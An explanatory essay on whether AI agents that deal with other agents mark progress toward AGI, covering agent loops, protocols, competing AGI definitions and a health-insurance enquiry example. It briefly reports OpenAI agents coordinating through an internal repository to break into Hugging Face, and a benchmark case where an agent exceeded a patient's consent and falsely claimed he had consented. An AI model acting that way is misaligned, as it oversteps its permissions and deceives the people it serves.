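# Are AI agents that deal with other agents a step toward artificial general intelligence?

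## What agents are and how they deal with one another

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal step by step. An AI model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Companies sell agents that write software, book travel and answer customers, and some of these agents now deal with other agents as well as with people. Researchers and companies disagree about whether this brings us nearer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly a system that can do, or learn to do, the full range of cognitive tasks that people can.

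In a hypothetical example, a patient whose doctor has ordered a knee MRI tells a personal agent to find out whether the insurance plan will pay for it. The agent writes to the insurer's agent, which asks for the membership number and the type of scan, looks up the plan, and answers that the plan covers the scan if the doctor gets approval first. The patient's agent reports this to the patient.

Each agent is built around a *model*, here a large language model, which is a program that reads and produces text. The model cannot open a database or send a message by itself, so the agent also has *tools*, which are pieces of software it can call, such as a search engine, a phone line or, on the insurer's side, the records of what each plan covers. An ordinary program called the *harness* gives the model instructions and memory, runs the tools the model picks and returns the results to it. The *agent*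 is the model, tools and harness together. Its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for, which is the patient in one case and the insurer in the other.

One model can drive many agents, as the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) explains, so the patient's agent and the insurer's agent might run on the same model and differ only in their instructions, tools, memory and principals. A conversation between two agents may therefore draw on only one model's general knowledge, plus each agent's private files.

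The word "agent" also has a broader meaning. In Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, from around the start of 2025, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says his field has for decades viewed all AI systems as agents, some of them very simple. By that definition, a spam filter is an agent. In the narrower sense, an agent must be a model that acts through tools and responds to the results.

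### The loop inside an agent

The harness starts with a record called the *history*, which at first contains only the task of finding out whether this plan covers this scan. The model reads the history and chooses an action, such as sending a message to the insurer's agent. The response is called the *observation*, and here it is a request for the membership number. The harness adds the action and the observation to the history, and the model reads it again to choose the next action. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the harness reaches its limit on the number of rounds.

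Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the same loop as three equations. For one agent at step *t*:

$$\alpha_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(\alpha_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = f(h_t, \alpha_t, o_t)$$

$h_t$ is the history so far, and $h_0$ contains only the task. The language model supplies the decision function $\pi$, which turns the history into an action $\alpha_t$, a call to one of the available tools with its details filled in. $E$ is the environment, whatever responds to the action, and $o_t$ is the observation it returns. The function $f$ appends the new pair to the history. It also has to cut the history when it exceeds the model's context window, the amount of text the model can read at once. In a long exchange, an early detail such as the membership number can therefore be lost.

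Kim and colleagues pass messages between agents through a separate layer of software that coordinates the team, which suits a team with one developer. A patient and an insurer have no such shared coordinator, and from the patient's side the insurer's agent is part of the environment $E$. The patient's agent sends a message and gets text back, much as it would from a search engine. Unlike a search engine, the insurer's agent runs its own loop. It keeps a history of the conversation and can ask a question in return, refuse, or misread the request.

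A system with only one such loop is a *single-agent system*, no matter how many tools it calls or how often the model reviews its own work. Two or more agents that exchange messages or share memory form a *multi-agent system*.

Some questions don't need a loop. Kim and colleagues count a task as "agentic" only if the best strategy that interacts with the environment beats the best one-shot answer by more than a set margin. The scan question would qualify, because the terms of the plan are in the insurer's records and the patient's second message depends on the reply to the first. Kim and colleagues expect that some tasks which now take many steps may need only a single answer as models improve, so whether a task needs an agent depends partly on current models.

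### Whom the agents work for

When all the agents serve one principal, their relation is *delegation*. Often an agent or program called an *orchestrator* divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines the results. Fortune (2026) reported that Muse Spark, a model Meta released in April 2026, can start subagents that reason about different parts of a task in parallel.

Kim and colleagues compare four ways to organise such a team. Independent agents have no contact with one another, and a last step only joins their outputs. In a centralised team every message passes through the orchestrator, while in a decentralised one all agents write to one another over several rounds of debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some direct contact between workers. The designer must also decide whether the orchestrator may overrule a worker, whether memory lasts from one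 round to the next and what ends the work. Kim and colleagues found that whether a team does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task.

In the scan example, the two agents are *agents of different principals*. Neither agent can see the other's files, and the two principals may want different things. A live demonstration in October 2026 came close to this situation. Meta's personal agent, Muse, connected to an agent of the mortgage lender Rocket and within moments obtained a preapproval letter for a Rocket executive, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra's Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents*. Because the applicant worked for the lender and the partners had arranged the demonstration, it is good evidence that the connection works but weak evidence of how the agents would handle a difficult application.

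The AI company Anthropic ran a less scripted experiment called Project Deal. It gave agents to 69 employees, who specified what they wanted to buy or sell, their prices and their other preferences. The agents then posted listings and made offers and counteroffers in chat channels without checking every decision with the employees. Exame reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000, and that the employees exchanged the actual goods, including snowboards and ping-pong balls. The participants were all volunteers from one company, which set the rules and gave each of them a $100 budget.

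Companies have also begun to try this with each other. Exame, drawing on a Google Cloud case study, describes a pilot in which agents of the food distributor Gordon Food Service and its supplier Tyson Foods exchanged information to find products and follow sales. Each company kept its tools and internal data to itself.

In an *open population*, agents with many different owners meet without a common task or a fixed partner. The Indian Express describes a dinner in New York for 22 founders and investors, 14 of whose agents met in an online chatroom during the meal. The organiser limited the chat to 30 minutes, banned links and let the agents share only what their owners had permitted. One guest said the agents "didn't achieve anything, but it was fascinating to watch them try". Moltbook, a message board for agents that drew wide attention in February 2026, is a larger example. Its most popular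 threads are about software bugs, permissions and the limits of context windows.

Some cases don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. During training and evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, an agent that could not obtain a file left a request in an internal repository meant for distributing software. Other agents found the message and posted their own requests, which turned the repository into a message board, according to Exame's account of OpenAI's technical report. In July, large groups of OpenAI's agents worked together through such a board to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These agents had a single developer, but no orchestrator had introduced them, so their contact resembled an open population more than delegation.

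### What the protocols standardise

Agents from different makers need a shared format for their requests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides one for requests from an agent to its tools, defining how the agent reaches data and calls a service. Anthropic introduced it in late 2024, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Visa later adopted it, according to PYMNTS's *Google Debuts Payments Protocol for Agentic Commerce*.

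Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, provides such tools through WebMCP, a proposed standard for agents inside a buyer's web browser. An agent at the checkout gets three tools: `get_checkout` reads the order, `update_checkout` changes details such as the address, and `complete_checkout` places the order once the buyer has authorised it. The Paypers' *Shopify lets AI agents complete checkout via WebMCP* explains that the agent no longer has to work from screenshots of a page built for human shoppers.

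The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google created in 2025, gives agents a common way to present their capabilities to one another, pass on tasks and follow the replies. More than 150 organisations supported it by April 2026, according to Linux Foundation figures cited by Exame. In the scan example, A2A could carry the question to the insurer's agent and the answer back, while the insurer's agent used MCP to search the plan records. The two protocols' roles can overlap, since PYMNTS also lists talking to other agents among the uses of MCP.

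Both protocols leave the substance of the exchange to the model. The patient's agent has to pick the right party to ask, decide how much of the medical history to reveal and recognize that "covered with prior approval" is a conditional yes. In the New York chatroom, all the agents had a working channel, and the opening message invited each to name a request for help and an offer of help, but some misunderstood and asked a question instead of making a request. If exchanges between agents require general intelligence at all, they require it for choices like these.

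It can also be hard to establish whom an agent represents. Many personal agents sign in with the customer's password and one-time code, so the company's records show an ordinary human login. *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026), a Help Net Security report on a vendor's remedy, calls this impersonation rather than delegation. Some companies have chosen to block agents instead. Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026, and in October JPMorgan Chase stopped outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts. In *Principal Agent Protocol (PAP)* (2026), Baur claims that existing agent-to-agent protocols identify agents as belonging to a platform, not as delegates of a person, though he is promoting his own protocol.

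Meta and Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents, developed the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, for this purpose. A customer's agent starts at a business's website and may begin as a guest, which can be enough for a question about returns. For work on an account, the customer signs in and grants either read-only or write access. The business chooses whether to respond through its web pages, through interfaces built on standards such as MCP, or through its own agent for tasks that need conversation, such as a warranty claim, according to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*.

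Formal internet standards are further off. In January 2026 Dave Raggett of the World Wide Web Consortium described plans for a working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. The group would produce, among other things, a protocol for collaboration between agents, probably starting from A2A. Rosenberg and Jennings (2026) put forward a draft, *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocol*, in July, but the Task Force had not endorsed it.

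### What people could use in late 2026

Programmers could already put several agents on one job. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has a feature called agent teams, in which agents message one another and share a task list. Exame reports that the feature is experimental and off by default.

Meta announced Muse, a personal AI agent, on 8 September 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*, 2026). According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and it checks with the user before it sends an email or makes a purchase. Each user's Muse runs on a separate computer in Meta's cloud, alongside a second agent, the Sentinel, which must approve everything that Muse sends to the internet.

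The same design prevents other people's agents from reaching a user's Muse. Contact with businesses goes through the Poppy protocol. Sierra released version 1.0 on 13 November 2026, and its page of posts by its co-founder, *Bret Taylor*, lists the protocol as active for all Muse users and enabled for every Shopify merchant. But a merchant may answer through web pages, so the number of enabled merchants doesn't measure how often one agent deals with another.

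OpenAI's Dots are personal assistants inside ChatGPT. They first appeared in September 2026, and in December OpenAI opened them to Plus subscribers worldwide. A Dot has a computer in the cloud, can use more than 10,000 plugins and can complete a purchase that its user has approved, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. It may also delegate a job to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

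OpenAI still planned to give each Dot an email address and to have Dots help during meetings. Samir Ahmed, who leads the work on them, told reporters on 1 December that OpenAI also wanted Dots to be able to communicate with one another but was not actively working on it, Exame reported.

According to Scientific American, OpenAI has listed agents as the third of five steps toward AGI, but the listing does not show that they are one. An agent that can resolve a question with another agent, such as the one about the scan, may be a step toward AGI, or it may be narrow automation, which does a fixed kind of task well but cannot transfer that ability to different tasks. If it is a step, the progress may lie in the single agent or in the dealings between agents.

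## What general intelligence means and what would count as a step toward it

Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, and Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel popularised it among computer scientists from 2001. Many who adopted the term felt that their field had become too narrow. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the usual example was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. Researchers have since proposed many definitions of AGI, which differ widely on how much progress toward it an agent that can get an answer from an insurer represents.

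### Success across many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compared definitions from psychology and reduced them to one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from the history so far. An environment $\mu$ is a rule that produces the agent's observations and rewards, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. The set $E$ contains every environment where total reward stays within this cap and that a computer could in principle simulate. $K(\mu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each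 extra bit halves the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so an environment whose shortest program is 20 bits long counts about a thousand times as much as one whose shortest program is 30 bits long. The sum $\Upsilon$ is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of betting on the simplest explanation that fits the data. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10, although Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that fits the same numbers and continues with 58. An agent that bets on simple patterns will do well on average under these weights.

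Deep Blue gets a very low score because it earns a high reward in one fairly complicated environment, chess, and almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward, because that program earns a little reward in almost every environment.

$E$ contains all computable environments, including many with other agents in them. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays banknotes on a table and reacts to each answer the player gives. For a patient's agent, the insurer's agent is likewise part of the environment $\mu$, and the formula has no separate term for dealing with others. A full description of the insurer's agent would take a very long program, so success with that one agent adds almost nothing to the total. An ability to work out what any other party knows and wants could add much more, because it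 would help in many environments.

Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so the formula defines intelligence without giving a usable test. The ranking of two agents can also change with the choice of reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure the programs. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The definition still has influence at Google DeepMind. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, describes machine intelligence as a continuum that passes through human-level AGI and ends at a theoretically perfect agent.

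### Learning rather than skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure must account for the knowledge built into the system (its *priors*), the practice it has had (its *experience*), and how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before (the *generalisation difficulty*). Chollet describes skill as "merely the output of the process of intelligence".

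Suppose two agents each settle 95 of 100 insurer enquiries, but one learned from 50 earlier enquiries and the other from 500,000. They are equally skilled, but if they started with the same built-in knowledge, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A success rate is therefore weak evidence of intelligence unless we know how much practice the agent had. That is hard to find out for language models, because they have read so much text before the first enquiry.

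Chollet's definition of intelligence conflicts with Legg and Hutter's over a system that has every answer stored in advance. Legg and Hutter accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would count as intelligent if it worked in enough environments. Chollet objects that a system with unlimited built-in knowledge or experience can be highly skilled at any number of tasks and still have little ability to generalise. His ARC puzzles are an attempt to test for learning instead. Models made large gains on the latest version in 2026.

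### Performance, generality and autonomy

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) places systems on a grid of performance and generality instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. *Performance* is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. *Generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given performance.

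An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and an Expert system at least the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives the 99th percentile as the threshold for the next level, now called Exceptional. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version. To be a "Competent AGI", a system must reach at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues also require general systems to have abilities such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask a person for help. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its rivals as Emerging AGI, because these systems wrote short essays competently but did worse on most other tasks.

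*Autonomy*, or how much a system does without a person directing or approving it, has its own scale. Morris and colleagues discuss autonomy as a matter of how people choose to deploy a system. The top level is "AI as an Agent", which the newsletter Import AI (2023) explains as fully autonomous AI. This is stricter than the usual meaning of "agent". Meta's Muse, for example, would not reach this level because it checks with its user before it sends an email.

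A system can have a lot of autonomy and little generality, or the reverse. A chatbot that helps with law, cooking and algebra but waits for each question has some generality and little autonomy. An insurer's agent that answers coverage questions all night with no staff on duty has a lot of autonomy and perhaps almost no generality. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets numerical thresholds that reflect this difference in its two lowest levels. The lowest level, fixed automation, must score at least 0.95 for autonomy on scripted workflows but fails when the workflow changes slightly. The next level requires only 0.5 for autonomy on bounded tasks, but the system must use at least three tools and succeed 60% of the time under mild changes.

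In Morris and colleagues' framework, an agent is not closer to AGI just because it needs less supervision or is more widely used. They judge a system by what it can do, whether or not anyone deploys it, so the support of more than 150 organisations for the A2A protocol does not count as a step toward AGI.

The grid is weakest at the border between narrow and general. Scientific American notes that Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks, or how many, make a system general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to the two-way split and propose five degrees of generality, based on the number and variety of tasks an agent masters. An insurer's agent that also learned to book travel could move up their scale a little, but it would still be narrow in the grid.

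### Ten kinds of ability

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' classification of human mental abilities based on over a century of test results. Ten domains from the theory each count for a tenth of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storage of long-term memories, retrieval of those memories, vision, hearing and speed. They leave out physical abilities such as touch and movement.

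Hendrycks and colleagues reported scores of 27% for GPT-4, from 2023, and 57% for GPT-5, from 2025. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics and all 10 for reading and writing, 9 for knowledge, 7 for reasoning and 6 for hearing. It got 4 each for working memory, retrieval and vision, 3 for speed and none for storing long-term memories. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so 57% doesn't measure what the best models can do now. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still used these scores.

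Dealing with other agents is not one of the ten domains. The closest ability is theory of mind (working out what others know and believe), which is worth 2 points out of 100. Planning and adaptation (inferring an unstated rule from feedback) are worth 1 point each. GPT-5 earned full marks for theory of mind and planning but nothing for adaptation. A model can earn all these points by answering test questions, without negotiating with anyone.

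Long-term memory is worth more and is a bigger problem for agents. An assistant that remembers yesterday's correction, or a procedure it learned last week, shows the storage ability on which both models scored zero. Developers usually compensate with a long context window or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they can create "a brittle illusion of general capability". They argue that long contexts are expensive and fail on tasks that accumulate weeks of material, and that a search tool fetches facts but does not let the system learn from experience.

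A developer could reply that the customer uses the whole agent, not the bare model, and that saved notes are as much a part of the agent as its tools. Morris and colleagues' rule of judging capabilities rather than the processes behind them supports this reply, provided the notes actually function as memory. The dispute is partly about whether to test the model alone or the model with its harness.

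*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the ten-domain definition leaves out autonomous action and doesn't make clear whether good answers to prompts are enough. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that weighting the domains equally is also a choice, and they warn that a system with a total of 90% but no long-term storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes its own map of human cognition and claims that existing efforts still miss parts of it and lack solid comparisons with people.

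### Paid work and OpenAI's five stages

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Because this definition requires autonomy, a chatbot that only answers questions could not qualify, however good its answers were. Agents therefore matter more under this definition than they do in Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains.

Morris and colleagues see two problems with the charter's focus on economic value. Some tasks that take intelligence, such as artistic creation, may have no clear economic value, and legal or social obstacles may keep a capable system from doing valuable work. They also note that the charter sets a high bar, closer to their Exceptional level than to Competent. Hendrycks and colleagues add that a narrow technology, such as the iPhone, can be worth a fortune. The charter's plural "systems" also leaves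 open whether a thousand narrow agents, each better than people at one job, would together count as AGI.

OpenAI also has a list of five stages, which became public in 2024: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. Agents, the third stage, are systems that act for a user. The last stage is AI that can do the work of a whole organisation. The list shows the order in which OpenAI expects these systems to arrive, but an earlier stage may not be necessary for a later one.

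OpenAI's list makes doing the work of an organisation the last step to AGI. Genewein and colleagues instead describe a system more capable than large organisations of people as superintelligence, which lies beyond AGI. They name large collectives of agents as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence.

### One claims agent, six verdicts

Suppose a patient's AI agent resolves 95% of its enquiries to insurers. It works alone and knows the websites of the insurers it usually deals with. When one of them opens a new claims website, the agent fails there, and neither instructions nor repeated attempts help. Was building this agent a step toward AGI?

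| Definition | Progress? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Almost none | The agent earns reward in a few complicated environments, which have tiny weights |
| Chollet | No | It has one skill and cannot acquire the next |
| Morris and colleagues | No | It may perform well, but only on a narrow task |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No | It adds nothing in any of the ten domains |
| OpenAI's charter | A little, if it outperforms people | It does a small piece of paid work without supervision |
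| OpenAI's five stages | Yes | It acts for a user, which makes it an agent |

The 95% is a success rate, not a percentile. If experienced clerks settle 98% of the same enquiries, the agent may do worse than the median clerk and miss the Competent level even as a narrow system. If the clerks settle only 80%, the agent may reach the Expert level.

Suppose the agent can learn the new website in ten attempts and still knows it a week later. Its overall success rate hardly changes. Its standing under OpenAI's charter hardly changes either, until the new ability brings it more work. Its result on Chollet's measure changes most, because ten attempts is very little experience. The agent has also shown some of the learning that Morris and colleagues require of a general system, and some of the long-term storage that GPT-5 lacked. But one website is a narrow test, and an evaluator would want to see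 the agent learn several quite different tasks.

Some researchers think it is a mistake to try to define general intelligence and steps toward it. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist in people or in machines. Different problems need different abilities, and these can conflict. For example, young children learn quickly but plan badly. If she is right, no agent can be a step toward AGI, although we could still ask how many tasks an agent can do and how quickly it learns new ones. Arseny Moskvichev, a machine learning engineer, makes a more practical complaint in Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. He says that because the goal is so poorly defined, there is no roadmap to it and no reliable way to tell when someone has reached it.

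### Forrester's verdict

On 6 September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived, referring to GPT-6 Astra. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had worked with Hendrycks on the ten-domain definition, replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the analyst firm Forrester agrees with Huang's conclusion, based on criteria it had published in August 2025. Forrester does define AGI, as software that acts autonomously toward goals in different domains by learning new skills, collaborating with people and machines, and building software tools. It expects AGI to arrive in four stages, the first of which is "competent".

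Forrester finds that Astra meets all the criteria for that stage, some of them barely. The model wrote its own software libraries while playing unfamiliar games in the ARC-AGI-3 test, which Forrester counts as tool-building. It also learned during the test, but it lost what it had learned when the run ended. Collaboration is the weakest point. The first stage requires only that a system clarify its goals through back-and-forth with a user, and Forrester says current models do this unreliably. They don't negotiate trade-offs or adapt to a person's preferences over months.

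Forrester wrote its criteria down a year before applying them, which counts in its favour. But a system could reach the first stage, "competent", without meeting the firm's own definition of AGI. The definition calls for autonomous action across domains, while a "competent" system may work within one domain and under close supervision.

Other definitions would give a different result from the same facts. Hendrycks and colleagues would give little or no credit for long-term storage to learning that disappears at the end of a session. Morris and colleagues also require much more for "Competent", which they set at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. Forrester's announcement is best read as an analyst firm's judgement that Astra has met a fairly undemanding standard, which is compatible with Marcus's view that AGI has not arrived.

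### Four meanings of "a step"

Two people can agree on what AGI is and still disagree about whether agents are a step toward it, because "step" has several meanings.

Agents may supply an *ingredient*, an ability that AGI needs, such as pursuing a goal through a long series of actions. An experimenter could test this by disabling the ability in an otherwise capable system. The ability is an ingredient if the system then fails at a large share of the tasks people can do. Sometimes the definition of AGI settles the question without an experiment. OpenAI's charter requires autonomy, for example, while Hendrycks and colleagues don't. Even if an ability is an ingredient, supplying it may not be much progress toward AGI, since AGI also needs arithmetic, which pocket calculators could do decades ago.

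An agent's success may instead be *evidence* that the system already has some general ability. How strong the evidence is depends on how often a narrow system would succeed at the same thing. If $G$ means that the system is general, $N$ that it is narrow and $S$ that it succeeds, then

$$\frac{P(G \mid S)}{P(N \mid S)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(N)} \times \frac{P(S \mid G)}{P(S \mid N)}$$

The left side gives the odds that the system is general once we have seen it succeed. These equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of a general system's chance of success to a narrow system's. To use invented numbers, if a general agent settles a routine enquiry 95% of the time and a narrow one 90%, the ratio is about 1.06, and a success should hardly change anyone's mind. If a general agent masters an unfamiliar website 80% of the time and a narrow one 5%, the ratio is 16.

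The evidence claim is therefore stronger when success carries over to tasks unlike those the agent practised, and weaker when small changes make the agent fail or a simple script does just as well. Scores on tests designed for people can mislead here because, as Mitchell points out, a machine that scores well can't necessarily do what a person with the same score could.

The claim that dealing with other agents makes an agent more capable is a causal one. A fair experiment would give two copies of one agent the same amount of training, let only one practise with other agents, and then test each copy alone on unfamiliar tasks. The claim fails if both do equally well, or if the copy that practised with others is better only at negotiating. Genewein and colleagues make a broader causal suggestion, that data AI systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world could make up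 for a shortage of good training data. An agent could generate such data without ever meeting another agent.

Finally, the network of agents as a whole might be a general intelligence even though none of its members is one, an idea called patchwork AGI. An evaluator would test the network as a single system and then test its members separately. The claim holds if the network meets a definition of AGI and no member does. It fails if the best member does as well alone, or if the people who run the network supply the missing abilities.

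Some of the definitions allow this possibility. Legg and Hutter place no limits on what goes on inside an agent, so $\pi$ could be a network. The grid from Morris and colleagues includes Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. They class it as general but "Non-AI", since people do the work.

These distinctions settle some apparent disagreements, such as whether Deep Blue was a step toward AGI. Legg and Hutter's low score for it implies that winning at chess was poor evidence of general ability. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Scientific American that narrow goals such as teaching a computer to play games later helped to advance machine intelligence. Her claim is about causes, so it is compatible with the low score.

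The same thing can happen with the claims agent. A developer calls it a step toward AGI because any general assistant would have to handle such enquiries, and a critic answers that it fails on a new website. They aren't contradicting each other, because the developer is talking about an ingredient and the critic about evidence.

Other disagreements remain after people agree on terms. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI because they could discuss and do so many things. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough, and that a model that can do mathematics but is often wrong is not yet good enough to count. Both sides judge general ability by the models' behaviour, but they disagree about how reliable a broadly capable system must be to count as AGI.

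## What an agent must do to get health information from an insurer

Getting the knee MRI covered can take six steps, and some of them need far more intelligence than others. Deadlines and data rules differ by plan type, so suppose the patient lives in the United States and bought the plan on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance.

There are four main ways to reach the insurer. An agent can sign in to the insurer's web portal or phone it. The doctor's office can also send messages in X12, a set of fixed electronic formats that American healthcare providers and insurers use to do business. The newest channel is the application programming interface (API), through which one program requests data from another. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, requires many insurers to offer a set of these APIs, generally from January 2027 (CMS 2024).

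| Step | Channels | What it mainly needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prove identity and authority | Portal login, phone, signed form | Lookup, and judgement about what the patient has permitted |
| Check eligibility | X12 270/271, portal, phone | Lookup |
| Find the coverage rule | Plan documents, portal, API from 2027 | Language |
| Request prior authorisation | X12 278, portal, fax, API from 2027 | Lookup and language |
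| Reconcile contradictory answers | Phone, portal and X12 | Judgement about which answer to trust |
| Challenge a wrong denial | Written appeal, then external review | Language, and judgement about the insurer's claims and interests |

### Identity and authority

The insurer needs to know which member the agent is asking about and whether the agent may act for that member. A name, date of birth and membership number identify the member. The agent's authority is harder to establish because a member's permission has limits.

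HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, gives patients and generally their personal representatives access to the records a health plan holds about them. The plan may take up to 30 calendar days to respond, according to HealthITSecurity's *Exploring the HIPAA Privacy Rule's Right of Access Provisions*. Patients have a narrower right to have records sent directly to someone else, such as a company that runs an agent, and a federal court struck down part of that right in 2020, according to the federal health department's *Important Notice Regarding Individuals' Right of Access to Health Records*. An agent that signs in with the patient's password avoids the wait but impersonates the patient.

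*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests how well agents respect these limits. The three researchers, all affiliated with an organisation called Baba, turned 47 real patient-advocacy cases into simulations. In each one, an agent contacts a simulated patient, insurers, clinics and suppliers, while a fixed program decides what each party knows and checks every action the agent takes. Fourteen models attempted each case three times. They achieved everything the patient needed in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke a rule in 254 of those 921. Of the incidents in which an agent lacked a necessary permission, 82% involved the patient's consent.

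In one case, a patient who wanted a mobility scooter allowed Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, to contact his primary care office. The agent later booked an appointment at a wheelchair clinic, gave the clinic his date of birth and membership number, and claimed that he had signed a consent for the visit. His consent covered only contact with the primary care office. A program can check whether a consent form exists, but the agent also had to judge whether the form covered this clinic.

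### Eligibility and the coverage rule

To check whether a patient has coverage, the doctor's office sends the insurer a 270 message and the insurer returns a 271. A patient's agent would normally look for the same facts in the member portal or ask by phone. Kearney (2026), who runs a company that automates this work, explains in *Healthcare's Agent Bytecode* that all these requests have the same purpose, so software can convert them into one format and reject any that lack a patient identifier. The agent is looking up information, even when it has to hold a conversation to get it.

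Active coverage doesn't guarantee that the plan pays for this scan. The insurer's rule might require six weeks of physiotherapy before a knee MRI unless the doctor suspects a torn ligament. The agent has to find that rule and compare it with the patient's records, which takes skill with language, including the ability to notice when the rule doesn't settle the case.

*Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, a 2026 study from South Korea, found that language models were weakest at recognising when eligibility could not be determined. Six models used the national reimbursement guideline to classify 222 cases as eligible, ineligible or undeterminable. Their overall accuracy ranged from 77.9% to 88.7%, but they recognised only 44.6% to 70.3% of the undeterminable cases. An agent that mistakenly treats such a case as settled won't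 request more information from the insurer. The figures may not carry over to American policies or newer models.

The new federal rule will let an agent look up some of this information instead of having to read for it. The insurer's Prior Authorization API must list the items and services the insurer covers and identify the documents required for a request.

### Prior authorisation

The doctor's office normally submits the request, so the patient's agent has to deal with a third party. The agent should make sure the office sends the physiotherapy notes with the form. The office may use the portal, a fax or an X12 278 message, and from 2027 it can use the API. The insurer must respond through the API by approving the request and stating when the approval ends, denying it for a specific reason, or asking for more information. Insurers under the rule have had to give a specific reason for a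 denial since January 2026, whatever the channel. Patients will also be able to see information about their authorisations through a separate API.

An agent can easily get the insurer's deadline wrong. CMS gives many insurers seven calendar days to answer a standard request and 72 hours to answer an urgent one, but plans sold on the federal marketplace are exempt from these limits. For this patient's insurer, HealthCare.gov's *Internal appeals* page lists 15 days for a standard request and 72 hours for an urgent one. An agent that found only the seven-day limit would complain to the insurer eight days too early.

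Filling in the forms is difficult for agents as well. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 135 administrative tasks using a simulated hospital records system, two insurer portals and a fax system. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, completed 38.3% of the prior authorisation tasks and 36.3% of all tasks. Agents often avoided downloading or uploading files, and forgot details they had read earlier. Newer models may do better.

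A well-written letter alone may not get the scan approved. In *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology*, Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5 write letters for 29 kidney-medicine scenarios. They assessed the letters' correctness and reasoning, so the study doesn't show how insurers would have responded.

### Two contradictory answers

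The portal may show that the scan needs no approval while a phone representative says it does. Kearney points out that different teams, or even different contractors, may have built an insurer's portal, phone system and electronic interfaces. The agent should first check that both answers concern the same plan year, procedure and clinic. The insurer may, for example, require approval for a scan in a hospital but not in an independent imaging centre.

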